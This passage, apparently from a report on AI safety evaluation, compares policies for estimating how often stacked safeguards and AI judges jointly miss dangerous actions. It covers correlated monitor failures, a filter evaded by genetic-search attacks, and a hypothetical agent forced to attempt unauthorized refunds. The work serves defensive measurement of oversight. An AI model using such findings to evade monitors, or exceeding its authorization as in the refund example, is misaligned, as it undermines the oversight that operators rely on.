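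Engineers in functional safety, the field covered by the standard IEC 61508, commonly allow for shared causes of failure with the beta factor, which gives an estimate between independence and the worst case. A value borrowed from other equipment could be badly wrong for AI judges. If 10% of each judge's misses had a shared cause, Yang's two judges would miss about 2.0% of dangerous actions together. The measured rate was 5.2%, which would require a shared cause for about 46% of each judge's misses.

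Srivastava's R-BED proposal of November 2026 has the most explicit rule, which is to default to Fréchet bounds unless the developer has demonstrated independence. The developer also needs evidence that a control works before relying on it. Srivastava grades this evidence from weakest to strongest: the control exists, its design has been reviewed, it has passed a test against a threshold fixed in advance, or an independent party has verified the test results. A control whose failure could have severe or irreversible consequences must reach at least the third grade.

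A hypothetical refund agent shows how strict this is. In 25 forced attempts to make an unauthorized refund, none succeeded, but the true success rate could have been as high as 13.7%. This was above the 10% threshold, so the claim that the control worked remained unresolved. After a new control was added, an independent reviewer found no successes in 60 attempts, which lowered the upper limit to 6.0% and supported the claim.

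Srivastava's method for measuring what one control adds is similarly cautious. Testers cause the same failures with the control on and off, then divide the upper limit for the harm rate with the control by the lower limit without it. In a hypothetical test, 12 of 40 failures led to harm without the control and 1 of 80 with it. The observed rates suggest that the control prevents 96% of the harm, but the cautious calculation gives only 59%. Nobody has yet tested R-BED in practice, and Srivastava leaves open whether its rules would block many systems that experts consider acceptable.

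### Three policies on the same data

A developer could choose among three policies. A blanket worst case applies to every population. Separate assumptions use independence for ordinary requests and the worst case for attackers. Measured credit starts from the worst case, but replaces it with the upper 95% confidence limit of the joint miss rate wherever the developer has tested the layers together. The table applies each policy to the two studies, using upper limits for the single miss rates in the worst case as well:

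| | Rules and a judge, no attacker | Two judges, no attacker | Six safeguards, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured joint miss rate | 1.3% | 5.2% | 57% |
| Blanket worst case | 12.9% | 12.9% | 69% |
| Separate assumptions | 1.4% | 1.1% | 69% |
| Measured credit | 2.3% | 7.0% | 62% |

The blanket worst case gives the same estimate for the first two stacks, although one lets through four times as much as the other. Separate assumptions give a very accurate estimate for the first stack but one that is nearly five times too low for the second. Estimates using measured credit are somewhat too high in all three columns but rank the stacks correctly.

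This comparison favors measured credit because the estimates come from the same data as the measured rates. The limits under attack are also a little too narrow because their calculation assumes that 300 attempts at 100 goals are independent. If attempts at the same goal have a correlation of 0.6, the 62% limit rises to about 64%, close to the 65% that got past the best safeguard alone.

Separate assumptions do better if the developer does not assume independence. With a correlation of 0.6 between pairs of AI judges, the top of the range Yang found, the estimate for the second stack is 6.8%, almost the same as with measured credit. But that correlation also came from testing layers together, so the developer would be relying on someone else's measurement.

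A company with a 5% ceiling would reject both stacks tested without an attacker if it used the blanket worst case, and accept both if it used separate assumptions. With measured credit, it would accept the stack that combines rules with a judge and reject the one with two judges.

### What each policy needs and how it can fail

The blanket worst case needs the least evidence, but it still needs a miss rate for each layer, measured on the right requests. Alotaibi and Ahmed's likelihood filter blocked every request when they added the same fixed attack text to each one, but 72% of attempts using the genetic search succeeded. A developer who had tested only the fixed attack would have reported a worst case close to zero for any stack that included this filter.

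Using separate dependence assumptions for attackers and ordinary users requires the most knowledge. The developer has to estimate the mix of the two groups, identify which group each request comes from, and justify the assumption for each group. An error in any of these can make the risk estimate too low, and attackers who imitate ordinary users can cause all three errors at once.

A few dozen trials can be enough to justify crediting a stack of safeguards with a lower miss rate than its best layer. If the best layer misses 5% of requests, 59 independent trials without a joint miss show with 95% confidence that the stack does better. The lower the best layer's miss rate, the more trials are needed to show that the other layers add anything.

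A developer can also misuse confidence limits by testing many stacks and reporting the most favorable result. Each 95% limit has up to a 5% chance of being too low. With ten independent tests, the chance that at least one is too low can reach 40%. Choosing the stack on one set of requests and measuring it on another avoids this problem. Yang and Alotaibi and Ahmed similarly recommend using pairwise results to select layers and then measuring the assembled stack.

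Measurements also go out of date, sometimes without the developer noticing. While Yang was collecting verdicts from one AI judge, the provider answered 50 of 112 batches with a different model version from the one requested. In 36 of those, the only sign was a field that recorded which model had replied. Even when the recorded version stayed the same, the judge missed 72 dangerous actions under one set of test conditions and 48 under another. A developer who uses another company's judge should log the version of every reply and withdraw the credit when the version changes.

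Credit measured on ordinary requests does not apply to attackers. A developer who wants a limit that holds for any mix of requests has to use the highest limit among the populations, usually the one for attackers, where the measured rate is close to the worst case anyway. Measured credit makes the dependence assumption safer, but to benefit from the lower rate on ordinary requests, the developer still has to estimate what share of requests are ordinary.
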